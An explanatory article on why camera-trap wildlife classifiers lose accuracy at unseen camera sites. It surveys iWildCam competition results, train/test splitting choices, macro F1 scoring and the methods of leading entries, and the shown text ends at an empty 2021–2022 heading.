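# Why wildlife classifiers fail at new camera-trap sites: the evidence from iWildCam

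## What does it mean for a camera-trap classifier to work at a new site?

Camera traps are fixed cameras that take pictures when a sensor detects motion or heat. Ecologists use them to find out which animals live in an area, and increasingly identify the animals with a classifier, a program that assigns each image a species name. Classifiers can be very accurate on new pictures from the cameras that supplied their training images, but they do much worse on pictures from other cameras, even when the species and region are the same. Much of the evidence comes from iWildCam, a series of competitions that began in 2018, and from a benchmark based on the 2020 competition. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built this benchmark, a fixed dataset with fixed scoring rules, and published it in *WILDS*, a collection of ten such datasets.

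### What a camera trap records

A camera trap stays in one place, so thousands of its pictures share the same background. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), the first controlled study of classifiers failing at new sites, describes how each trigger sets off a sequence, a short burst of images at about one frame per second. Wind or heat rising from the ground can also set off the sensor, and sometimes the animal walks out of view before the burst ends, so many images are empty, meaning they contain no animal. About half of the pictures in *The iWildCam 2020 Competition Dataset* (2020) are empty, and the share at a single location can reach 70%, according to *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021).

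Many of the pictures are taken at night, when most cameras use an infrared flash and record in shades of grey. *SatoyamaCT* (Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset from Japanese farmland and woodland in which 9,583 of 12,642 animal pictures, or 76%, are infrared. Nobody frames the shot, so the animal may be blurred, far away, too close to fit in the image or mostly hidden behind a bush. Biologists who cannot identify it from one frame look through the rest of the sequence and follow its movement. Some then give the whole sequence one label, as Koh and colleagues note, so a frame may be labelled with an animal that has already left it.

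The equipment is cheap by the standards of field research. *Addressing significant challenges for animal detection in camera trap images* reports that a suitable camera costs 200 to 800 US dollars and needs a few visits to change batteries and memory cards. The greater expense is having people look at the pictures afterwards. Alsini (2026) observes in *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, a review of 201 studies, that wildlife, weather and vegetation determine how quickly images accumulate, which the research team cannot control. Until the images are labelled, researchers cannot use them to estimate how many species live in a valley or whether a population is shrinking, so they want to automate the labelling.

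### Seen and unseen cameras

A classifier works at a new site if it correctly names the animals in that site's pictures before anyone has labelled any of them. A site, or location, is the place where one camera stands. A camera is called "seen" if it supplied training images and "unseen" if it did not. Performance at unseen cameras matters because people must label the training images, which takes up time the classifier is meant to save. A project may run hundreds of cameras, so the practical course is to label pictures from a few pilot sites, train the classifier on them, and use it everywhere else. Biologists also move their cameras to new places over time.

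Each camera has its own background, light, viewing angle and mix of species, with some animals appearing daily and others never. Machine-learning researchers call a group of data with its own statistics a domain, and in iWildCam each camera is a domain. Koh and colleagues define a probability distribution $P_d$ over images $x$ and labels $y$ for each domain $d$. The training set is a sample from a weighted mixture of the training cameras' distributions, and the test set comes from a mixture of other cameras' distributions. A test on new images from the training cameras is in-distribution (ID), and a test on images from unseen cameras is out-of-distribution (OOD). The gap is a model's ID score minus its OOD score, in points.

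Standard training ignores which camera took which image. Its technical name is empirical risk minimization (ERM), and it consists of a search for the model $f$ with the smallest average loss over all $n$ training images:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ is large when the model gives the correct label $y_i$ a low probability. Nothing in the formula refers to the camera.

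Almost everyone starts with a pretrained model, which has already learned general visual features from a broad collection such as ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own task. For example, in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) took an existing classifier of European wildlife, replaced its last layer with an untrained one for 28 British classes, and trained only that layer for five passes over the data. In a longer second phase, the last 4 of the network's 24 blocks could also change, in steps a hundredth of the size. Smaller steps reduce the risk of erasing the general features that make the pretrained model useful.

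A classifier can learn any feature that lowers its average loss, including shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not in the conditions of use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) discusses the common example of a network that recognizes cows on grass but fails on a cow on a beach. Its medical example is closer to camera traps. A pneumonia classifier did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from others. It had learned to tell hospital systems apart, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from the patient's hospital and the local rate of the disease.

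Suppose a camera faces a water trough where nine out of ten animals are cows. A model that recognizes the trough and labels every animal there a cow is right nine times out of ten, without using any of the animal's pixels. At another trough, where nearly all the animals are deer, the same rule is wrong nearly every time. It takes separate experiments to establish whether real classifiers behave like this and how much of the gap it would explain.

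### Splitting by image and splitting by camera

Developers set aside some labelled images for testing, and how they choose those images determines whether the test can reveal a shortcut. They usually draw a random sample, say a tenth of all the images. This is sensible for unrelated photographs but not for camera-trap images.

A camera might take a burst of five frames as a deer lifts its head. If each frame has a 90% chance of going into the training set, the chance that a test frame's four neighbours are all left out of that set is 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand. Nearly every test image therefore has a near-copy in the training set, showing the same animal in almost the same pose. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that models memorize near-identical images as well as exact copies, so memorization may account for much of a good score on such a test.

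Keeping each sequence whole on one side of the split removes these near-copies, but not the shared background. The trough is still there a month later, so a test image from that month shows the model a familiar scene. Fergus grouped images by file information and visual similarity before splitting them. A later audit found no near-duplicates across the split, but 16–18% of the held-out images still shared a camera's framing with a training image. Only a split by camera, which puts all of a camera's images on the same side, keeps test backgrounds out of training.

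| How the images are split | Near-copies from the same burst in training? | Same background in training? | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, image by image | Yes | Yes | Performance on near-copies of training images |
| By sequence or by day | No | Yes | Performance on new images from seen cameras (ID) |
| By camera | No | No | Performance at unseen cameras (OOD) |

Geirhos and colleagues give the general reason why the upper rows cannot expose a shortcut. When the test images come from the same distribution as the training images, a model that relies on the trough can score as well as one that relies on the animal.

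The choice of split can greatly change a classifier's measured accuracy. In *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020) tested six networks under both kinds of split, using 47,279 images taken in bursts of five at 36 locations in Alberta. The best single network identified 95.6% of images correctly when the test set was a random tenth of the images. They also trained on 80% of the locations and tested on the remaining 20%, repeating this five times with different locations held out. The same network then averaged 68.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points across rounds.

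Unfamiliar scenery does not explain the whole 26.9-point gap. The bursts inflate the higher figure, so it overstates what the network could do even at cameras seen in training. The lower figure is reduced by species that occurred at only a few locations. When those locations fell into the test group, the network had to identify species it had no training examples of. The iWildCam 2020 data avoid this second problem because the organizers removed test images of any class absent from the training set. The experiment does show that the same dataset and network can yield a figure in the nineties or the sixties, depending on how the data are split.

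Many published figures still come from the easier test. Of the 201 studies in Alsini's review, 61 tested only on a random split of their own data, the same number that held out whole sites. The share with any test beyond the training data is 62% and has not risen since 2020. Test images from a separate source can also overlap with the development data. Fergus drew an out-of-distribution test set from a citizen-science archive, found that 1,039 of its 21,640 images were byte-for-byte copies of images in the development archive, and removed every sequence that contained one.

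In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that ecologists care mostly about accuracy at a fixed site over time, and less about rankings on unseen sites. For a team whose cameras stay put, the ID score is more relevant than the OOD score, but it can still overstate how accurate the classifier will be later. Plants grow, seasons change and animals migrate, so a test on days scattered among the training days is easier than a test on next year's pictures. Beery and colleagues interleaved their days on purpose, to measure the effect of a new place separately from that of a new season.

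### Why the score is macro F1

Accuracy, the share of images with the right label, says little when most images are empty. A program that answered "empty" every time would reach 90% at a camera where nine pictures in ten have no animal in them. Researchers therefore score each class separately. For the class "cow", precision is the share of the model's "cow" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of actual cow images that the model labels "cow". F1 combines them:

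$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, so it is low whenever either is low. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a class of ten images counts as much as a class of nine hundred.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, of which 900 are empty, 90 show cows and 10 show ocelots. The model labels 5 empty images "cow", 10 cow images "empty", and all 10 ocelots "cow".

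| True class | Answer "empty" | Answer "cow" | Answer "ocelot" | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty (900) | 895 | 5 | 0 | 895/905 = 0.989 | 895/900 = 0.994 | 0.99 |
| Cow (90) | 10 | 80 | 0 | 80/95 = 0.842 | 80/90 = 0.889 | 0.86 |
| Ocelot (10) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0/0, counted as 0 | 0/10 = 0 | 0 |

The model is right on 895 + 80 = 975 images, an accuracy of 97.5%. Its macro F1 is the average of the three class F1 scores, 0.99, 0.86 and 0, or about 0.62. Anyone who set up the camera to look for ocelots would conclude from these labels that there are none. Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 for their benchmark because protected and endangered species are rare by definition and often the most important to monitor.

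Macro F1 is noisy when a species has few images. Ten ocelot images may come from only two bursts, perhaps of one animal on one night. If the model had got those ten right and nothing else had changed, accuracy would have risen slightly, to 98.5%, while macro F1 would have jumped to 0.97. This problem also occurs in real data. All three red-squirrel images in Fergus's test set come from a single sequence. Koh and colleagues count "empty" as a class, whereas Fergus leaves it out of the average, which would lower macro F1 in the example to 0.43. Koh and colleagues also average only over the classes that occur in a given test set, so scores on two test sets with different species are not strictly comparable.

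The size of a gap also depends on which score is used. When Schneider and colleagues switched from the random split to the split by location, their best network's accuracy fell 27 points, but its F1 fell only about 10 points, from 0.794 to 0.698.

### Why machine-learning researchers study camera traps

In many tests of OOD performance, researchers create the shift themselves, for example by recolouring handwritten digits, swapping the background behind an object, or training on cartoons and testing on photographs. Such tests isolate one cause, but Koh and colleagues point out that robustness to an artificial shift may not carry over to the shifts that arise in real use. Camera traps provide a real shift, because conservation projects routinely train a model on some cameras and use it on others. Every image comes with a record of the camera that took it, and there are hundreds of cameras,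 so a training method can in principle compare them and find what holds across them. People adapt to a new camera with little effort, which gives some reason to think the task is solvable.

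## How was the failure at new sites first measured?

The accuracies that first drew ecologists to automatic labelling were measured on images from cameras that were also in the training data. *Automatically identifying, counting, and describing wild animals in camera-trap images* (Norouzzadeh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) used Snapshot Serengeti, a public collection of 3.2 million images of 48 species from 225 cameras in Tanzania. One network filtered out empty images, and a second identified the species. The best single network got 93.8% of species right, and averaging the predictions of nine networks raised this to 94.9%. The volunteers who had labelled the collection were right 96.6% of the time when checked against experts. The system could match the volunteers' accuracy on 99.3% of the data if people labelled the rest, where its confidence was lowest. This would have saved the volunteers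 more than 8.4 years of full-time work.

Norouzzadeh and colleagues knew that near-identical images could inflate their result, so they kept all the images from each burst together in either the training set or the test set. They trained on 284,000 bursts and measured the accuracies above on 3,800 others that experts had labelled. But they split the data by burst rather than by camera. With more than 1,200 training bursts per camera on average, every background in the test set had almost certainly appeared in training too. In 2018, Beery and colleagues reviewed earlier work on camera-trap classifiers and found no results for unseen locations.

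### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

Snapshot Serengeti was not suited to a controlled test of new locations because one label could cover up to ten frames, with the animal in only a few of them. Beery and colleagues therefore built their own dataset, CCT-20, from the Caltech Camera Traps collection, which holds 243,187 images from 140 locations. They randomly chose 20 locations in the American Southwest, which together have 57,868 images. The plants and animals were roughly the same across this one region, so the dataset tested whether a model could recognize familiar species against an unfamiliar background. Its 15 animal classes include single species, such as coyote, and broader groups, such as "bird". At least three crowd workers per image drew boxes around the animals, so models could be tested on cropped images of the animals as well as on whole images.

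The researchers randomly chose nine of the 20 locations, called "trans-locations" in the paper, to supply the test images from unseen cameras. They used images from one more location for validation, to decide when to stop training. The remaining ten locations, or "cis-locations", had the training cameras. Images these cameras took on odd days became the test set for seen cameras, and images from even days were used for training, apart from a share held back for validation. This left 13,553 training images, 15,827 test images from seen cameras and 23,275 from unseen ones.

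Alternating days between training and test puts every season in both sets, which keeps season out of the comparison. Beery and colleagues had found that splitting the data at a single cut-off date made the test harder at cameras seen in training.

The classifier was Inception-v3, a standard network pretrained on ImageNet. Beery and colleagues fine-tuned it on images shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, with random cropping, mirroring and colour changes. They saved two versions from each training run, one they expected to do best at seen cameras and one they expected to do best at unseen cameras. They used labelled images from the validation camera to choose the version for unseen cameras, so a team with no labels from any new site might do slightly worse than the published figures.

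### Twice as many errors

The main measure was top-1 error, the percentage of images for which the model's highest-scoring answer is wrong. On whole images, excluding empty ones, the error was 19.06% at seen cameras and 41.04% at unseen cameras.

| Input | How a sequence counts | Error, seen cameras | Error, unseen cameras | Gap in points | Relative increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Each frame separately | 19.06% | 41.04% | 21.98 | 115% |
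| Whole image | By its most confident frame | 17.70% | 34.53% | 16.83 | 95% |
| Whole image | Correct if any frame is | 14.92% | 28.69% | 13.77 | 92% |
| Crop | Each frame separately | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.42 | 140% |
| Crop | By its most confident frame | 7.06% | 15.77% | 8.71 | 123% |
| Crop | Correct if any frame is | 5.52% | 12.06% | 6.54 | 118% |

Beery and colleagues also trained a version with "empty" as a sixteenth class, and its errors were nearly the same, at 20.83% and 41.08%. This gave little support to their suspicion that a network would rely more on the training backgrounds if it also had to decide whether an animal was present.

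Cropping images to the animal roughly halves the gap in error rate between seen and unseen cameras, from 22 percentage points to 11, but the relative increase in error rises from 115% to 140%. A biologist can use the gap in points to estimate the extra mistakes at a new site. In 10,000 animal pictures, the whole-image classifier will get about 2,200 more wrong than it would at a familiar site, and the crop classifier about 1,140 more. The relative increase shows whether cropping helps with new places in particular. Cropping removed 57% of the errors at seen cameras and 52% of those at unseen cameras, so it improved the classifier by about the same proportion at both.

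One reason may be that cropping, besides hiding the scenery, enlarges the animal to fill the network's input, which helps with a small or distant animal at any camera. The crop still shows the light, the viewing angle and some of the vegetation around the animal. The relative measure grows large whenever the starting error is small. A rise from 1% to 3% is an increase of 200%, although only two more images in a hundred are misclassified. One cannot tell from these figures alone how much of the failure comes from the background. People also drew the boxes, whereas a field system has to find the animal first, as later tests of cropping required.

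### Sequences and detectors

Beery and colleagues also scored whole sequences, as biologists do when one frame is unclear, and tried two rules. Under the first rule, the model's most confident prediction in a sequence stands for the whole sequence. Under the second, a sequence counts as correct if the model got any of its frames right. Nobody could apply the second rule in practice, because it takes the true label to know which frame to trust, so it gives an upper limit. Even then the error at unseen cameras was about twice that at seen ones. (The paper's text gives the increase for crops under this rule as 92%, but that is the figure for whole images. The errors in its own table work out at 118%.)

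The network misclassifies some sequences because none of their frames is easy to identify. It labelled all three frames of one bobcat sequence "cat", with an average confidence of 0.82. In the first frame of another sequence, it labelled a bobcat in an unusual pose "raccoon" with a confidence of 0.84. The next frame showed only a blurred tail, and the last was empty. Such high-confidence errors are a problem for anyone who hopes to have a person check only the images the network is unsure about.

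Beery and colleagues also tested detectors, which draw a box around the animal. They trained two versions of Faster R-CNN, a common detector, and counted a box as correct if the area it shared with the hand-drawn box was at least half of the area the two boxes covered together. They scored the detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which summarizes precision across all levels of recall and is 100 for a perfect detector.

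The detectors' performance fell much less at new sites than the whole-image classifier's. Frame by frame, one version scored 77.1 at seen cameras and 70.2 at unseen cameras, and the other scored 77.6 and 71.4. Their error rose by about 30%, compared with 115% for the classifier. When each sequence was scored by its most confident frame, the results at seen and unseen cameras were within a point of each other, at about 85. Finding an animal in an unfamiliar place was evidently easier than naming it. But at the setting that found 95% of the animals, only about 1% of the boxes the detectors drew were correct.

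The detection results also show how the relative measure can be misleading. Under the any-frame rule, the first detector scored 95.0 at seen cameras and 92.1 at unseen ones. That gap of under three points is a 56% relative increase in error, while the seven-point gap for single frames is a 30% increase.

### Would more data have closed the gap?

Beery and colleagues expressed the cost of a new site in labelled images too. For each class they plotted the error against the number of training examples of that class, and fitted a line. According to these lines, a crop classifier needs 500 examples of a class to bring its error down to 5.33% at seen cameras, and 10,000 examples to do the same at unseen cameras. Whole images gave the same 20-fold difference, at an error of 18%. (Error here is one minus the area under the precision-recall curve, so it cannot be compared with the top-1 errors above.)

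The factor of 20 is rough, because the number of examples accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in error between classes (average r² of 0.261). The line is also probably an extrapolation at the 10,000-example end, since that many examples of one class would be three-quarters of the entire training set.

Labelling 20 times as many pictures from the same cameras might not fix the problem. In the supplementary experiments, Beery and colleagues trained the crop classifier on a quarter, a half and all of the images from each training camera, and accuracy at unseen cameras was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4% respectively. Using four times as many images raised accuracy by less than three percentage points, mostly from the first doubling. That gain is no larger than the gap between the 83.4% here and the 80.4% in the main experiment, which should have used the same set-up.

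Beery and colleagues also varied the number of training cameras, using 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. For a given number of training examples, performance at unseen cameras was stable with more than two training cameras. Even ten cameras offer little variety of backgrounds, so this result does not rule out that classifiers need such variety, and Beery and colleagues expected the gap to narrow with many more cameras. In a third control, they replaced the validation camera with each of two others, and the results hardly changed.

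The two test sets had similar overall proportions of species, so a difference in species mix was unlikely to explain the lower scores. But that comparison pools the cameras. Each location had its own mix of species, and a network could still have learned which animals to expect against which background. Beery and colleagues tried one remedy, a training method that discourages the network from learning features that distinguish the cameras, and saw no improvement over standard training. Other researchers later reused these images in DomainBed, a test suite for such methods.

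The study showed that the failure was real and large, even with season and unfamiliar species ruled out as causes. Its exact numbers deserve less weight because they come from ten training cameras and nine test cameras in one region, and from a 2018-era classifier with far less pretraining than current models. The paper gives one error rate per condition for all nine unseen cameras together, which doesn't show how much results varied among them. The study's 20 cameras also differed in many ways, including flash type (infrared or white), background, angle and distance. The experiment measured the total loss of accuracy at new cameras, but not how much each difference contributed.

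### What ecologists found on their own images

Ecologists soon ran similar checks on much larger collections. In 2019 Michael Tabak and colleagues trained a network on more than three million North American images. *Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat* (Norman, Bischoff and colleagues, 2022) gives its accuracy as 97.6% at locations in its training data, and Schneider and colleagues report 81.8% at a new location. This drop of about 16 points is smaller than the 22 points in the Southwest study. Schneider and colleagues thought that the millions of training images and the small test, which covered only four hoofed species at a single location, both helped to explain the smaller drop.

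The Alberta study was meant to be a sturdier test. It used six networks, from a 14-megabyte model designed for phones to one of 215 megabytes. Accuracy ranged from 91.0% to 95.6% at seen locations and from 63.5% to 68.7% at unseen ones. Every network lost between 27 and 29 points, so the failure was not specific to one design. Letting the six networks vote improved on the best single network by 0.3 points at seen locations and by 2.5 points at unseen ones, where accuracy was still only 71.2%.

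Schneider and colleagues suggested that ecologists collect at least 1,000 labelled images per species, because species with that many had an average recall of 0.97. They measured that recall on a random split, so it is weak evidence of how many images a project needs before it can move its cameras. They also attributed the drop to networks recognizing animals only against backgrounds seen in training. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

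Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, tried to solve the problem by training on more varied images. They combined images from 18 studies in ten US states and capped each species at 100,000 images per location, so that no animal or place would dominate. They trained the model on a random 90% of the resulting 2.98 million images. On the other 10%, it identified 58 species or groups, plus empty images, with 96.8% accuracy. They then tested it on four North American collections not used in training.

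| Test collection | Images | Accuracy | Correct answer among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatchewan, Canada | 5,200 | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Caltech Camera Traps | 218,147 | 56.2% | 74.4% |
| ENA24-Detection | 5,285 | 50.7% | 64.9% |
| Missouri Camera Traps | 5,008 | 36.3% | 65.2% |

The model seemed to transfer well to the Canadian images but looked useless on those from Missouri. Performance on one outside dataset is therefore a poor guide to performance on another. The Caltech result can be compared with earlier work on CCT-20, which comes from the same collection. Beery and colleagues got 59% accuracy at unseen cameras after training on 13,553 images from ten cameras in the region. The model trained on about 2.7 million images from elsewhere did no better. The comparison is loose, because the larger model had to choose among 59 classes instead of 16 and the test images were different,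 but it suggests that a large quantity of training data is not enough by itself.

A second model, which only separated empty images from images with animals, lost much less accuracy. Tabak and colleagues measured 97.3% on their own held-out images and between 90.6% and 94.1% on collections from South Africa, Tanzania and New Zealand. Like the detectors of 2018, the model could detect animals in places where identifying the species would have been much harder.

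Tabak and colleagues trained the species model on 1, 3, 6 and eventually all 18 datasets, and accuracy on the outside collections rose with the number of datasets. Datasets differ in region, habitat and camera placement, so the training data varied much more than in the Southwest experiment, which used one to ten cameras. But adding datasets would normally add images too, so it is hard to tell from this result whether the added variety or the added images mattered.

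In a study of tropical forest in Malaysian Borneo, Norman and colleagues separated the effect of variety in the training data from the effect of quantity. They divided their camera sites into five levels of logging disturbance, from untouched forest to open ground. They trained Inception-v3 on various combinations of levels, always with the same total number of images. In one version they split the data by burst, and in the other they held out 10% of the cameras at each level. For the split by camera, they kept only 14 classes that at least two cameras had recorded at every level. This avoided the problem of missing species, which had lowered some of the Alberta scores.

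A network trained on forest with one level of disturbance had an average F1 of 0.76 on new bursts from the same cameras. The average fell to 0.32 at other cameras in the same kind of forest and 0.27 at cameras in a different kind. The class lists for the two splits were not identical, so the first figure is only roughly comparable with the others. Even so, nearly all of the drop came with the change of camera, so a classifier may perform much worse at a new camera even within one type of forest.

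With the number of images held fixed, training on more levels raised F1 on an unfamiliar level from 0.27 with one training level to 0.41 with four. Each added level also brought in different cameras, so the gain may come from the cameras as much as from the kinds of forest. With all five levels in training, F1 at unseen cameras was still only 0.47. Cropping the images with an automatic detector raised it to 0.77, but this lost any animal that the detector missed.

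The results vary just as much across the wider literature. Alsini lists 28 systems with scores both within and beyond their training data, and the losses range from about six points to nearly seventy. The smallest loss was for a global classifier fine-tuned on local images, and the largest was for a model trained on one continent and used on another. The studies use different metrics, so an average of these losses would mean little.

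A more recent test shows how much a system's design can matter at new sites. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) compared four available models on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. One of them, DeepFaune-SSA, covers 33 kinds of African animal. It finds the animal with a general detector and then classifies the crop. None of the test images were connected with its training data, and it named the right species in 90.1% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of 89.4% to 90.8% that allows for differences between sites. Two models trained on the same regional data, but which found and named the animal in a single step, scored only 55.6% and 54.7%, partly because they detected no animal in about a quarter of the images. SpeciesNet, a classifier for more than 2,000 labels worldwide, scored 53.0% because it named a species in only 57% of images and gave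 a broader label, such as a genus or family, in most of the rest. When it named a species, it was usually right.

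## What did the iWildCam competitions ask, and what won them?

In 2018, the Southwest team helped turn its question into a public contest called iWildCam. The contest ran every year from 2018 to 2022 on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, as part of a workshop at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. The organizers released labelled images from some cameras and unlabelled images from others. Entrants uploaded answers for the unlabelled images, and Kaggle ranked the entries. More than 500 teams took part, according to the lead organizer's doctoral thesis, *Where the Wild Things Are* (Beery, 2023).

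| Year | Task | Training locations (images) | Test locations (images) | Metric | Organizers' baseline | Best documented entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Animal or empty | 70 (149,359) | 68 (125,589) | Accuracy | 74.1% | 93.4% (1st of 10) |
| 2019 | Species, in a new region | 143 (292,732) | 100 (153,730) | Macro F1 | 0.125 | 0.228 (7th of 336) |
| 2020 | Species, worldwide | 441 (217,959) | 111 (62,894) | Accuracy | 62% | 78% (10th of 126) |
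| 2021 | Species and number of animals | 323 (203,314) | 91 (60,214) | Counting error (lower is better) | 0.0348 | 0.0293 (1st of 42) |

The task, the cameras and usually the metric changed each time, so the scores do not show whether the field improved from one year to the next.

### 2018: animal or empty

The iWildCam competitions began with a simple task, separating images that contain an animal from empty ones, which Beery, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2019) describe in *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset*. The biologists they worked with could label about three images a minute and spent close to 500 hours per project labeling, so a reliable filter for empty images would save a lot of work. All 143 locations were in the American Southwest, as in the earlier study, and the organizers divided them at random. According to a summary of the rules on Tencent Cloud, entrants could start from pretrained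 models, but the organizers did not want them to train on images scraped from the web.

The baseline was a pretrained Inception-v3, the same network as in the Southwest study. Stefan Schneider, who later led the Alberta study, beat it by 19 points. His entry combined five VGG16 networks, each taking images of a different size, from 50 to 150 pixels. He trained them from scratch on randomly mirrored and blurred images, and found that VGG16, an older design, did better than several newer ones.

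This approach's win is surprising because the baseline had the advantages of pretraining and larger images, at 299 pixels. Very small images may hide some of the background detail that a network could memorize, but nobody tested that. Schneider also tried a model meant to remove associations with location, but it did not improve his results. The Southwest study had found the same with a similar method.

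The organizers estimated that up to 5% of the labels were wrong. If about 5% were wrong, even a perfect classifier would score only about 95%, and the winning entry had little room to improve. This fits the evidence from detectors that finding an animal at a new site is much easier than identifying its species.

### 2019: a new region with different animals

The second competition was far harder. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (Beery, Morris and Perona, 2019) used all the Southwest images for training and images from 100 locations in Idaho for testing. The test images covered eight classes: deer, elk, moose, pronghorn, black bear, wolf, mountain lion and empty. Only deer, mountain lion and empty also occurred in the Southwest images. A model trained on those images alone could therefore reach a macro F1, averaged over the eight classes, of at most 3/8, or 0.375, because it would score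 zero on the other five.

To supply the missing species, the organizers also allowed training images from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post photographs of plants and animals and identify them together, and from TrapCam-AirSim, a simulator that places artificial animals in artificial landscapes. Entrants could also use a ready-made animal detector, and could group the test images automatically but not label them by hand. The organizers trained their baseline on the Southwest images plus iNaturalist photographs of mammals that might live in Idaho, but it got only 27.6% of the test images right, with a macro F1 of 0.125.

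Neither the dataset paper nor Beery's thesis names the winner or gives the winning score. The best account of a leading entry is *Efficient Method for Categorize Animals in the Wild* (Abuduweili, Wu and Tao, 2019), by the team that placed seventh. The team used a detector to find each animal, cropped the image to it, and classified the crop with three pretrained networks. During training they rotated and blurred the crops, hid random squares, and turned some crops grey so that the networks would rely more on shape than on colour. At test time each network classified the original crop, a version with enhanced contrast and a grey version. Averaging the nine predictions gave a macro F1 of 0.228.

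The best single network achieved most of that score without the averaging, reaching 0.225 with the contrast-enhanced crops. The choice of network mattered more than the averaging. On unaltered crops, the smallest of the three, EfficientNet-B0, scored 0.224, while the much larger ResNet-101 scored 0.169.

Abuduweili and colleagues also classified whole images, without detection, and scored only 0.132. Cropping probably explains much of the difference, but the whole-image version used four other networks, and changing the network alone could move the score by 0.055.

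Two attempts to classify rare species better failed. Balancing the classes in the training data lowered the whole-image score from 0.132 to 0.121, perhaps because it made the training mix less like the mix in Idaho. The team also grouped eight rare species into two broad classes and used a second network to tell the members of each group apart. This system never labeled an image empty until the team added another network to detect empty images, which brought the score to 0.154.

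### 2020: cameras across the world

The Wildlife Conservation Society supplied the images for the third competition, which covered 276 species from 12 countries. Training and test locations came from the same collection, so entrants no longer had to classify images from a region with no labelled cameras. *The iWildCam 2020 Competition Dataset* also introduced the question of whether other kinds of data could help a classifier at unseen cameras. The organizers provided 13,051 iNaturalist photographs covering 75 of the classes, and satellite images of the area around each camera.

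Their baseline used camera-trap images alone. It was an Inception-v3 without pretraining, and they gave rare classes more weight by multiplying the loss on each training image by

$$\frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^{\,n_y}}$$

where $n_y$ is the number of training images of that class and $\beta$ was 0.9. The weight is 1 for a class with a single image, about 0.15 for a class with ten, and about 0.10 for any class with more than fifty. This helps only the very rarest species, since one with 60 images gets practically the same weight per image as one with 60,000.

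Beery gives the baseline's accuracy as 62% and its macro F1 as 0.62. The match is suspicious, because rare species usually pull macro F1 well below accuracy. When each image has one label, F1 always equals accuracy if it is computed from the pooled errors of all classes instead of averaged class by class. The reported 0.62 may be that pooled figure, which would be a poor measure of performance on rare species.

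### The recipe of the leading 2020 entries

The winner was a team from Megvii Research Nanjing, as *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* records without giving its score. The team described its approach on Kaggle's forum, and later entrants borrowed from it. Code for the third-placed entry is in a public repository belonging to wassryan, a developer also at Megvii. The clearest step-by-step account is by the entrant in tenth place, olgamie (2020), in *Classifying animals on camera traps using deep learning*, who entered to practise after an online course. The method has four steps:

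1. Run a detector over every image. The organizers supplied MegaDetector, a general detector for camera-trap images, along with the boxes it had drawn.
2. Crop each image to the animal. olgamie used every box to which the detector gave a confidence above 30%.
3. Train one classifier on whole images and another on crops, and take a weighted average of their predictions. If there is no usable box, rely on the whole image.
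4. Group the images into sequences by location and time, and give every image in a sequence the same label. olgamie chose the most common answer.

Megvii's team also ran both classifiers on a mirrored copy of each input. Writing $P$ for the predicted probabilities, its average was

$$P = 0.15\,P_{\text{image}} + 0.15\,P_{\text{mirrored image}} + 0.35\,P_{\text{crop}} + 0.35\,P_{\text{mirrored crop}}$$

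The crops therefore had 70% of the weight, the same share olgamie gave them. Suppose the whole-image classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.7 and "deer" 0.3, perhaps because the scene looks like a pasture, while the crop classifier gives "cow" 0.2 and "deer" 0.8. The combined probability of "deer" is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.65, so the final prediction is "deer".

The whole image is still useful because the detector misses some animals and a single crop shows only one member of a herd. The 2021 winners kept a whole-image classifier partly because it did better on herds.

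olgamie scored 68% with whole images alone and 78% with the full method. That entry used two modest networks on images of only 128 by 128 pixels, and doubling the resolution did not improve the crop classifier. The ten-point gain is good evidence that the recipe works, since the same person built both versions and tested them on the same cameras. But it combines the effects of the crops and of a second network, and possibly of the vote over each sequence, for which olgamie gives no separate score.

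### Did the satellite images help?

Each location came with a series of Landsat 8 satellite images taken between 2013 and 2019. The median was 147 images per location, according to the competition description on WILDLABS (2020), an online community for conservation technology. Each image covers a square about 6 kilometres wide and records nine bands of visible and infrared light at 30 metres per pixel. The organizers shifted the square's centre slightly to hide the camera's exact position.

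At that scale, satellite data cannot show the bush or water trough in front of the camera. At best, a classifier could learn from the data whether the camera stands in forest, grassland or farmland, and so which animals are likely to be there. The organizers thought the data worth trying because earlier research had shown that information from outside the image can improve species classification.

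None of the well-documented leading entries used the satellite images. olgamie mentions only camera-trap images. In 2021 the organizers added approximate coordinates for most cameras and features extracted from the satellite images, but the winners again trained their classifiers on camera-trap images alone, without the iNaturalist photographs. Entries could evidently do well without the extra data, but the competitions didn't measure what it would have added.

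### 2021 and 2022: counting the animals

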